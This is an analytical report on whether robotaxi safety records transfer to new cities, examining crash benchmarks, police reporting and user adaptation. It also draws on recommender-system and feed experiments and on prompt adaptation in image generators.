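A 2021 NHTSA standing order requires companies to report robotaxi crashes, but not miles driven. Since June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has exempted some minor crashes. A company must still report a crash within five days if anyone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. It must report other crashes only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

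A company must file a report if its robotaxi gently bumps a parked car, but usually doesn't have to if a driver gently bumps its waiting robotaxi. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one, because minor collisions had rarely helped its investigations.

The June 2025 change to federal crash reporting makes adaptation harder to study. If drivers in a new city start following robotaxis too closely, light bumps from behind should be an early sign, but many of those no longer appear in the federal data. Raw counts from before and after the change are also hard to compare.

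Police records undercount human drivers' crashes because many are never reported. Waymo corrects for this by assuming that police miss 32 per cent of injury crashes, which multiplies the human rate by about 1.47. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead left the human rate unadjusted and removed minor robotaxi crashes. They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, answering "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79. The company reports mentioned police involvement in 68 per cent of the "yes" cases, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 16 per cent of the rest, which suggests that the judgements were reasonable.

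Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of the "yes" and "maybe" crashes, and 25 of these were "yes". The published reduction of 68 per cent counts all 64. Counting only the 25 "yes" crashes would make the reduction 88 per cent.

The human crash rate also has to use the same unit as the robotaxi rate. A fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashed, so a collision between two human drivers must count twice in the benchmark. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure would make robotaxis look 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

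Both benchmarks leave out motorways, but they cover different areas. Teoh and colleagues used whole built-up regions, as the Census Bureau defines them. Waymo used the counties where it operates and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day. That probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison, because 41 per cent of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and night driving is riskier.

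### Why San Francisco looked worse

The published IIHS counts allow a calculation of how far chance could have moved each city's rate.

| City, 2021–24 | Waymo crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles (95% bounds) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | −35% |
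| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | +4% |

Austin's figure is based on two crashes, too few to show whether the true rate is above or below the human rate. It could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

Waymo compared better with human drivers in Phoenix than in San Francisco. The difference is too large to be chance, but most of it comes from the human drivers, whose rate was 1.9 times as high in Phoenix as in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate was 1.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, which could easily be due to chance.

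Differences in reporting may explain why police records show human drivers crashing half as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The rate of injury crashes was almost the same in both areas, at 1.27 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.33 in Phoenix, but these crashes made up 53 per cent of the police-reported total in San Francisco and only 29 per cent in Phoenix. Most likely, San Francisco's police records include fewer of the minor crashes. Arizona also requires a report once damage reaches $300, compared with $1,000 in California. Streetsblog SF (2026) likewise suggests that inconsistent reporting to police may explain San Francisco's result.

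This problem should affect injury crashes less, and the gap between cities nearly disappears when only those are counted. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 78 per cent below it in Los Angeles and 75 per cent below it in San Francisco. These figures are based on only seven, two and five Waymo crashes respectively, so the cities could still differ. Even so, the 35 per cent figure is probably due to a quirk of police records rather than to San Franciscans learning to exploit the cars.

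The estimates of human mileage are also in doubt. The official estimate for the San Francisco area rose by 29 per cent in 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting. Waymo's advantage over human drivers there in 2024 was 31 per cent using the reported mileage, but it would have been 46 per cent if human mileage had stayed at its 2023 level.

### Waymo's own figures reverse the order

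Waymo's figures for injury crashes run to June 2026 and include Atlanta. The bounds below follow from its mileage and rates.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles (95% bounds) | Benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | −65% |
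| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | −87% |

San Francisco had the smallest clear advantage in the IIHS study and has the largest here because the benchmarks differ. In Phoenix, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.47 times the IIHS one, which is exactly what the correction for unreported crashes would produce. In Los Angeles it is 1.44 times as high. In San Francisco it is 5.3 times as high, and still 3.6 times as high after the same correction. Waymo's own rates are also about twice those in the IIHS study because Waymo counts every alleged injury, but this applies in every city and doesn't explain the reversal.

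Geography most plausibly explains that factor. The IIHS benchmark for San Francisco includes Oakland and the surrounding area, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city, where human drivers crash more often per mile. Waymo's benchmark therefore better reflects the streets its cars use, but it depends on more modelling. Waymo's benchmark also applies one national estimate of unreported crashes everywhere, although Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between places.

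Austin's early result did not last. The fleet has had about 11 injury crashes there over 21 million miles, and the bounds on the reduction are 71 and 92 per cent. In Atlanta, with about seven crashes, the bounds are 74 and 95 per cent. Both calculations treat the benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Which number carries over to a new city?

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) uses the consistency of its results as evidence. It reports that the reductions held up even though, since the previous analysis, the company had unified its Bay Area service, begun driving to airports, and encountered new road layouts and traffic patterns in Atlanta. Carol Flannagan, who studies road safety at the University of Michigan, says in the same post that the consistency across locations supports the conclusions.

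Waymo's injury crash rate was 35 per cent of the human rate in Los Angeles, a 65 per cent reduction, and 10 per cent in San Francisco, a 90 per cent reduction. If Waymo had matched its overall reduction of 82 per cent in every city, San Francisco would have had about 99 of the fleet's 183 injury crashes and Los Angeles about 30. They actually had about 55 and 58, a mismatch too large for chance to explain.

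Waymo's own crash rate, without comparison to a human benchmark, varies much less between areas. If its cars had the same true rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in all five areas, differences as large as those in the table would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The rates for crashes that set off an airbag are closer still, from 0.23 in Atlanta to 0.32 in San Francisco, although the human benchmarks for those crashes range from 1.23 to 2.77.

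Using Phoenix's rate to forecast Atlanta's would have predicted 0.56 injury crashes per million miles. Applying Phoenix's 71 per cent reduction to Atlanta's benchmark would have predicted 1.86. The actual rate was 0.81. So far, Waymo's crash rate has carried over to new cities better than its percentage reduction relative to human drivers. That is a better argument for Waymo than the one the company makes. But the evidence comes from five areas in one country, and the bounds for Atlanta are wide enough to include a rate more than twice Phoenix's.

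### Who causes the remaining crashes?

Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle rear-end collisions, Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars, with bounds from 65 per cent less to 3 per cent more. The Waymo car was hit in 13 of these collisions and hit the other vehicle in two.

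Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reaches a similar result without using mileage, so the analysis can include every company that reports to NHTSA. Jang compares the types of crashes that driverless vehicles have with those in a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. Among driverless vehicles, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was between 23 and 46 per cent of the share among human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19 to 56 per cent.

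Jang then examined rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, a ratio of 0.121 (bounds 0.05–0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1, because every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. Excluding Waymo, the ratio is 0.143, but the bounds run from 0 to 0.45, so other companies' cars might do considerably worse.

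Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the companies' crash accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the one that struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way, apparently because it followed the operator's wording. Jang therefore calculated the ratio from the contact data. Teoh and colleagues had to judge who contributed to a crash from the same kind of accounts, so their findings could have the same bias.

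The method uses how often a vehicle gets hit as a measure of how much it drives. If automated cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio will make them look safer than they are. Jang sees no sign of this, because the automated vehicle was already stationary in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven vehicles. That check is weak, since a car hit while braking is still moving. The IIHS rates are more reassuring. If abrupt braking were a serious problem, other vehicles should rear-end Waymo cars more often than human-driven cars, but the best estimate is that they do so less often.

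#### A record that depends on other drivers

A car that causes few crashes has a low crash rate, but a large share of the crashes it does have depends on other people. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car the likely main contributor in five of its 64 crashes and a possible one in another five. In the other 54, or 84 per cent, the main cause was something other than the Waymo car.

If drivers in a new city made 30 per cent more of the mistakes that led to those 54 crashes, Waymo's crash rate would rise by 25 per cent with no change in its software. If its cars had been the main contributor to half of the crashes, the same change in local driving would raise the rate by only 15 per cent. So as the software improves, the total risk falls, but differences in how people treat the cars account for more of the risk that remains. The smaller gaps that drivers left when cutting in ahead of Waymo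 cars would matter for these crashes.

Waymo's latest figures show the same shift. Rear-end collisions account for 88 of its about 183 injury crashes, or nearly half. Among the injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance, they account for only about a sixth. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 expected under the human benchmark.

Waymo's crash rate doesn't rise and fall with the human rate from city to city, as might be expected if local drivers matter so much. One possible reason is that intersection crashes, which Waymo's cars nearly always avoid, make up about two-fifths of the human benchmark, while the rate at which people rear-end a careful car may vary less between cities. Alternatively, the counts may be too small to show the variation. Waymo's downloadable files divide crash types by city, so researchers could compare rear-end collisions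 directly.

### Did the rates change as residents got used to the cars?

In the IIHS study, only Phoenix and San Francisco have more than one year with a substantial number of miles. Between 2023 and 2024, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.53 to 0.96 per million miles in Phoenix and from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco. The rates could have fallen because other drivers learned how the cars behave. But Waymo was also updating its software and driving several times as many miles, possibly on different streets. Even with the two cities combined, chance alone would produce a change this large more than one time in ten.

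Atlanta offers the closest thing to evidence from a new city. Waymo's first results there covered 5.4 million miles to March 2026, with 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, which implies about five crashes. There were about two more in the next 3.2 million miles. The observed rate fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.6 per million miles, but with so few crashes, the data are also consistent with a doubling of the true rate.

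Waymo's main results combine all the miles it has driven to date, whatever software the cars were running. The company says, correctly, that dividing them by software version would weaken the statistics. But combining them means the published rates can't show whether a city became safer because its residents adapted, because the software improved, or both.

### Failures that came with new places

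Some of Waymo's failures after it expanded were unrelated to residents changing their habits. Its cars have driven onto flooded roads. In Austin and Atlanta, they also drove past stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. Every state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, so this software fault could have caused trouble in any city. A new place can expose such a fault if a situation arises there more often, or in a form that the software handles badly.

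Crash rates can miss these failures because a car that passes a school bus or blocks an ambulance without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is also working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

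Weather is a more predictable gap in the safety evidence. Waymo acknowledges that the cities behind its published record have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own rates nor its benchmarks include driving in snow. Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026, and Denver has snowy winters.

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, also expanded beyond San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues count 41 driverless Cruise crashes that might have merited a police report, including 32 in San Francisco and five in Austin. Cruise's mileage is missing, so these counts don't show whether its cars did better or worse in Austin. The researchers thought a Cruise car was or might have been the main contributor in 22 per cent of the company's crashes, compared with 16 per cent for Waymo, but the difference could be due to chance.

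Cruise's driverless service ended in October 2023, after another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged them. The Cruise car's response made the outcome worse. Even when other people start most of the crashes, a system's safety still depends on how it responds.

### How far the city record can be trusted

Sceptics argue that beating the average human driver is too easy. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, because their benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They write that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a service "safe". Waymo replies with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which compared its cars with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries. This comparison is tougher, but it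 still includes bad drivers.

Empty cars also weaken the comparison. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often automated and human drivers' crashes cause injury. Empty cars could also distort comparisons between cities, because a new service that drives more empty miles would have fewer injuries for the same number of collisions. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also 82 per cent below the benchmark. This is good evidence for the overall advantage, but it doesn't make the injury rates of two cities comparable.

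Waymo also supplies both the mileage and the accounts of its crashes. It publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, and the government can fine companies that file false reports. The IIHS study selected crashes differently and used a different benchmark, and it still found a large advantage overall. Neither source yet supports firm conclusions about deaths, because Waymo has not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison.

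The evidence for a large safety advantage over average human drivers is strong in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and good in Austin and Atlanta. Some of the variation in that advantage between cities is real, but much of it comes from the human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to open. The steady crash rates make a sharp rise in the next American city less likely, at least in similar weather. They don't show that residents adapt in the same way everywhere, because safer streets or better software could hide a difference in how drivers treat the cars.

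## What happens when the users of recommenders and chatbots adapt to them?

Robotaxi crash rates don't show how much of a change comes from residents' habits. But a company that recommends videos can randomly assign users to two versions of its ranking and compare the results. Such trials have shown that people adapt to recommenders, and that results from experienced users can be wrong for new users.

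### How the loop works

A recommender scores the available videos for each user, usually by predicting whether the user will watch, like or share them, and shows the highest-scoring ones. The operator trains the next version on what users choose from these, and that version determines what they see next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the predictions can be self-fulfilling, because people are more likely to click on a video in a prominent place. Users can't choose videos that the system leaves out, so the data don't show whether they would have liked them.

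In an invented example, a feed starts with equal numbers of football and cookery clips. One user watches 22 per cent of the football clips and 20 per cent of the cookery clips shown. After each round, the system sets football's share of the feed to match football's share of the clips the user watched. The ratio of football to cookery therefore grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. The last column shows the result if the system always reserves a fifth of the feed for an even mix.

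| Rounds | Football's share of the feed | Football's share with a fifth reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 56% |
| 10 | 72% | 58% |
| 20 | 87% | 59% |
| 30 | 95% | 59% |

The user's tastes never change, but an analyst who saw only the viewing record after 30 rounds might conclude that the user has almost no interest in cooking.

Tastes may also change with exposure. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user who clicks on an item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, where $\mu$ is the user's interest in it. Each click raises $\mu$ by a small step, and each showing without a click lowers it by the same amount. With a step of 0.01, the largest in the simulation, a user who starts with a 55 per cent chance of clicking reaches about 89 per cent after 500 showings, if we ignore chance variation.

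Jiang and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item the system keeps showing will eventually become extreme in one direction or the other. Random recommendations only slow this down. A steady supply of new items can prevent it, because the system never has to show any item too often. But these results depend on the assumed rule for how interest changes, which leaves out boredom.

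Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. When the recommenders trained on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced, users came to behave more alike without becoming better off. Behaviour converged most among the users who benefited least from the recommendations.

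Chaney and colleagues also pointed out that offline tests, in which an operator checks whether a new recommender can predict past choices it did not train on, favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the data. In the football example, a new system that offered more cookery would score badly on the old record, even though the user likes cookery almost as much as football. This is an example of what Trivedi and colleagues call the train-test-deploy gap.

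### Does the loop appear on real platforms?

Field data only partly support the early simulations. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens in which both the recommendations and the films people chose became less varied over time. They also cite a Facebook study in which users' own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the views they saw. The review in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes research that traced routes through YouTube's recommended channels toward radical content. But *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) notes that records of what people actually watched overturned the popular claim that YouTube's algorithm drives radicalisation.

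A safety measure that backfired provides a more direct test of the loop. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised these clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

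About 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app at night. Their night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Their total use was about 1 per cent higher for six weeks after the campaign, but that difference then disappeared.

Luo and colleagues estimate that night use rose by 93 per cent among people who received a reminder because of the boost. That percentage overstates how much those people changed, because it is relative to the average night use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign.

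The researchers' explanation is that the system had shown some users too few celebrity clips to detect that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more related entertainment. Over the next eight weeks, gaming's share of the feed was 3.9 per cent higher in the first group than in the second, and the share for books was 2.4 per cent lower.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that night use rose. Celebrity entertainment's share of the feed was 0.6 per cent higher after the campaign, a much smaller difference than for gaming. The platform's scores also depend on the time of day, so people who had got into the habit of staying up later might have received more late-night entertainment even if the system had learned nothing new about their tastes. Users also watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost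 every category, which could reflect a better match between videos and tastes or a change in the users themselves.

If Luo and colleagues are right, the effect of such a campaign depends on what the local recommender has failed to learn. On a platform that already showed its users plenty of celebrity clips, the same reminders might not increase night use. The campaign's results in one user base would then poorly predict its results in another, even if both groups reacted to the message in the same way.

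### Do people click with the algorithm in mind?

Some users choose their clicks partly to influence what they will see later, whereas the football example assumes that they simply watch what they like. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for this behaviour with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions, and could like, dislike, skip or restart them.

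The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they also told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information. The player actually chose every song at random from the same pool, so differences in the songs can't explain differences in behaviour.

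Participants who were told that likes and dislikes mattered gave an average of 11.7 in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm their tastes faster.

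The information about likes may have worked partly as an instruction. If people were using it only to improve their recommendations, it should have had a stronger effect on those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no strong evidence of this. The comparison between people who did and did not expect recommendations is more convincing, because the instructions that set this expectation mentioned no particular button. Expecting recommendations also affected how often people paused or moved around within a song, which none of the instructions mentioned.

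Older and younger participants both adapted, but in different ways. Expecting recommendations led people under 35 to skip quickly more often and older people to use the other controls more. It also led frequent users of music services to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 more for occasional users. Two user bases with the same tastes could therefore produce different data because one had more experience with recommenders.

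About 47 per cent of participants described behaving strategically on real platforms. That percentage is rough, because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Some participants said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 people and found that most tried to shape their own recommendations. Thirty-two had tried to influence what other people saw, for example by ignoring a post so that the platform would show it to fewer users.

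User adaptation makes evidence of harm harder to interpret. In the music experiment, a short message nearly doubled the number of likes and dislikes for songs from the same pool. If a regulator measured harmful content by counting dislikes or reports, two user bases could produce very different counts after seeing equally harmful material. A rise in clicks is also ambiguous. Cen and colleagues point out that users might click "like" more often under a new algorithm because they dislike its suggestions and want to change them. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) warns that a platform's algorithm can also misinterpret such behaviour, making its recommendations less accurate.

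A low rate of harm may also depend on users' skill. People who have learned to skip upsetting videos quickly may see fewer of them, while newcomers would see more until they learned to do the same. Data from experienced users would then underestimate the harm in a new market.

### The election experiments of 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Randomly chosen volunteers got a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranked feed. The chronological feed changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. In a companion experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Princeton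 SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, also says that the feeds changed what people saw, but that there was little evidence they changed political attitudes.

Guess and colleagues also reported that untrustworthy content's share of the ranked feed was 40.9 per cent smaller than its share of the chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook's owner, Meta, had changed the ranking during the experiment. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the original paper did not report them. In a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

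For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59. If the temporary changes had reduced that number by 24 per cent, the ranked feed would have had about 78 without them. By this rough calculation, the ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been 22 per cent instead of 41.

This calculation equates two different measures. Bagchi and colleagues rated news sources, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users who had been repeatedly reported. The temporary changes also covered only part of the experiment, which would make the necessary correction smaller, but a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect. The exact dates and effects of most of the changes are not public, so nobody outside Meta can determine the size of the correction.

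The randomisation was sound, and the experiment correctly compared the two feeds as they were that autumn. The dispute is over whether the result also holds for the ranked feed at other times. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results. Similarly, if a robotaxi company's cars drove more cautiously during a safety study, the results might not predict how safe they would be in ordinary service.

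#### Switching the algorithm on and off

Another possible explanation for the lack of any effect on attitudes is that people in the Meta experiment had already used a ranked feed, and taking it away may not undo its influence. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, regardless of which feed they had used before.

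Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, people who made this switch were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed party loyalty or hostility between parties.

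The accounts people followed help explain the difference. After switching to the ranked feed, 11.7 per cent of users followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. People who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found there, so that feed still affected the posts they saw.

However, the users who started on the chronological feed were not a random group. The ranked feed was X's default, and only 24 per cent of participants used the chronological one. People who turn off a default may respond differently from those who leave it on, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, the experiment shows why a test on experienced users may not predict the effects of a launch. If X had tested only switching the algorithm off, it would have found almost no political effect and missed the change among people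 new to the algorithm.

### One platform in seven countries

Comparisons between countries are easier when a platform uses one method in all of them. In a long-running experiment, Twitter kept nearly two million active accounts on a chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) used these accounts as a control group to measure how much Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified the posts of elected politicians in seven countries. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven, and favoured right-leaning news sources in the United States. The researchers found no evidence that it amplified the far left or far right more than moderate parties.

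The direction of the effect was therefore fairly consistent across countries. But seven countries are a small sample for predicting the result in an eighth. If each country's result were a coin toss, the right would come out ahead in at least six of the seven about one time in 16.

The result also depends on whether the analysis compares parties or individual politicians. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* points out that Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the ranking amplified them. Both results could hold if a few very popular accounts raise a party's total. The same audit describes an analysis of TikTok videos about Israel and Gaza in which pro-Palestinian videos had nearly five times as many views on average, but a lower median. A comparison between countries could similarly reflect a few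 famous politicians instead of a general difference in how users respond.

Newer audits provide less evidence about whether findings transfer between countries. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) covers one country and one election, and it cites an earlier audit that found YouTube's U.S. recommendations to be left-leaning. So even within one country, a finding about one company's algorithm may not apply to another's. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date.

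The seven-country study also measured amplification without separating the effects of the ranking software from those of users' habits. Through their likes and replies, users in two countries could have led the same software to rank content differently. Where the results agreed, people in those countries might have adapted in similar ways, or adaptation might have mattered little.

### When users rewrite their prompts

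People who use chatbots and image generators adapt by changing their prompts, the written instructions they give the model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much this adaptation contributes when a better model replaces an old one. In December 2023, they asked participants to reproduce a picture using OpenAI's image generators, and analysed the results of 1,893 people. Each person had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best-performing fifth of participants received a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the older DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which a language model first rewrote their prompts, without telling them which they had.

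The researchers scored each image by its similarity to the target and later ran the same prompts through both models. If $Q(m,p)$ is the average score when model $m$ receives prompts $p$, the improvement from the old model to the new one has two parts:

$$Q_{\text{new,new}}-Q_{\text{old,old}} = \big[Q_{\text{new,old}}-Q_{\text{old,old}}\big]+\big[Q_{\text{new,new}}-Q_{\text{new,old}}\big]$$

The first label in each subscript is the model, and the second shows which model's users wrote the prompts. The first bracket is the gain from putting the old prompts into the better model. The second is the further gain from prompts that people wrote while using that model.

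The total improvement was 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The model accounted for 0.0084, or 51 per cent, and the new prompts for 0.0079, or 48 per cent. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer and were more likely to build on their earlier attempts. When the researchers ran these prompts through DALL-E 2, the prompts did no better than those DALL-E 2's own users had written. The users' adaptation therefore helped only with the model they had adapted to.

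The even split is uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.024 implies that the gain from new prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the estimate to nearly twice it. The experiment also covered only one change of model and one kind of task.

A company that deploys the better model to new users can't transfer its existing users' habits along with it. If the new users still write prompts suited to the old model, they will get only the part of the improvement that comes from the model itself. Quality measured with experienced users would then overestimate the quality newcomers will get, by about half of the improvement in this case.

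That shortfall might not last long. The participants learned by trial and error within one session, and people at all skill levels seemed to benefit from adapting their prompts. But the task made learning easy, because they could see the target picture next to each result. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may not recognize a wrong answer, and so may not learn to ask a better question.

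Automatic rewriting of prompts was a poor substitute for users' own adaptation. It removed 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, because the language model often added details or changed what people had meant. An operator that rewrites newcomers' prompts to help them could therefore make the results worse, at least when the rewriting serves a different goal from the user's.

Jahani and colleagues measured quality, so their result doesn't show how much of a chatbot's safety record comes from its users. Experienced users might learn which answers to check, which would make the record look better than what newcomers would experience. But they might also learn wordings that get around the model's safeguards, in which case a new user base would get fewer harmful answers at first. The campaign against late-night viewing is a reason not to assume that a safety measure will have its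 intended effect, but it involved a video feed, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for chatbots.

### How far the comparison with robotaxis goes

With random assignment, platforms don't have to estimate a benchmark from police records, as the robotaxi studies do. The control group lives in the same country at the same time as the treated users, and the same logs record both groups' activity. The numbers are also far larger. Luo and colleagues could detect a 1 per cent change in total use, while Waymo's crash rate in Atlanta is based on about seven injury crashes.

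A platform can give two neighbours different feeds, but everyone on a street meets the same robotaxis. A robotaxi trial would therefore have to assign whole districts or cities at random, and there are far fewer of those than users. People also drive through several districts, so they would carry habits learned in one into another.

Trials on individual users miss some of the adaptation that follows a full launch. Video creators have little reason to change what they make when a platform alters the feeds of a few thousand people, but if it alters everyone's feed, they may start making whatever the new ranking promotes. The experiments on Facebook and X could not measure that response because most users and creators remained on the usual system.

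Most of these experiments measured clicks, time or opinions, which platforms and researchers can record for every participant. Serious harm to users is rarer and may happen away from the platform, outside its logs. A driver who misjudges a robotaxi also risks an immediate collision, while a user who misjudges a recommender usually gets a few unwanted videos. People may therefore experiment more freely with a feed than with a car, and how quickly they learn to use a feed is weak evidence of how quickly a city's drivers will adapt to robotaxis.

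## How can adaptation be told apart from other differences between places?

Researchers can learn how local drivers adapt to robotaxis only by observing cities that have them, but several things change in those cities at once. Over time, residents see more of the cars, the operator updates the software and expands to more streets, and regulators revise the reporting rules. Any of these can change the crash rate. This is an identification problem, so more data of the same kind won't show which one did.

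### Two cities and two years

In this invented example, two equally dangerous cities get robotaxis, and the operator replaces version 1 of its software with version 2 everywhere at the end of year 1. The figures are crashes per million miles.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A opens in year 1 | Version 1, residents new to the cars: 2.0 | Version 2, residents with a year's exposure: 1.8 |
| B opens in year 1 | Version 1, residents new to the cars: 2.0 | Version 2, residents with a year's exposure: 1.8 |
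| B opens in year 2 instead | No service | Version 2, residents new to the cars: 2.0 or 1.8 |

If both cities open in year 1, the rate falls by 0.2 in each. Any one of residents' new habits, the better software, a mild winter or a looser reporting rule could explain the whole fall. Adding a hundred more cities that opened in the same year would not separate these explanations, because exposure, software and the date would change together in all of them.

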